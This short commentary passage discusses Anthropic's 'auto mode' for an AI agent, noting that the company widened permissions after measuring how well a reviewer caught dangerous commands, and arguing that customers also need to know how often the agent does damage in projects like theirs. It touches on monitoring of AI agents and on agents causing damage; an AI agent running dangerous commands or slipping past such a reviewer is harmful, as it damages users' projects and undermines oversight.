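Anthropic's switch to auto mode is probably the closest a vendor has come to widening permissions based on measured evidence. But the company's experiment measured how well the reviewer caught dangerous commands. A customer would also need to know how often the agent does damage in a project like their own.
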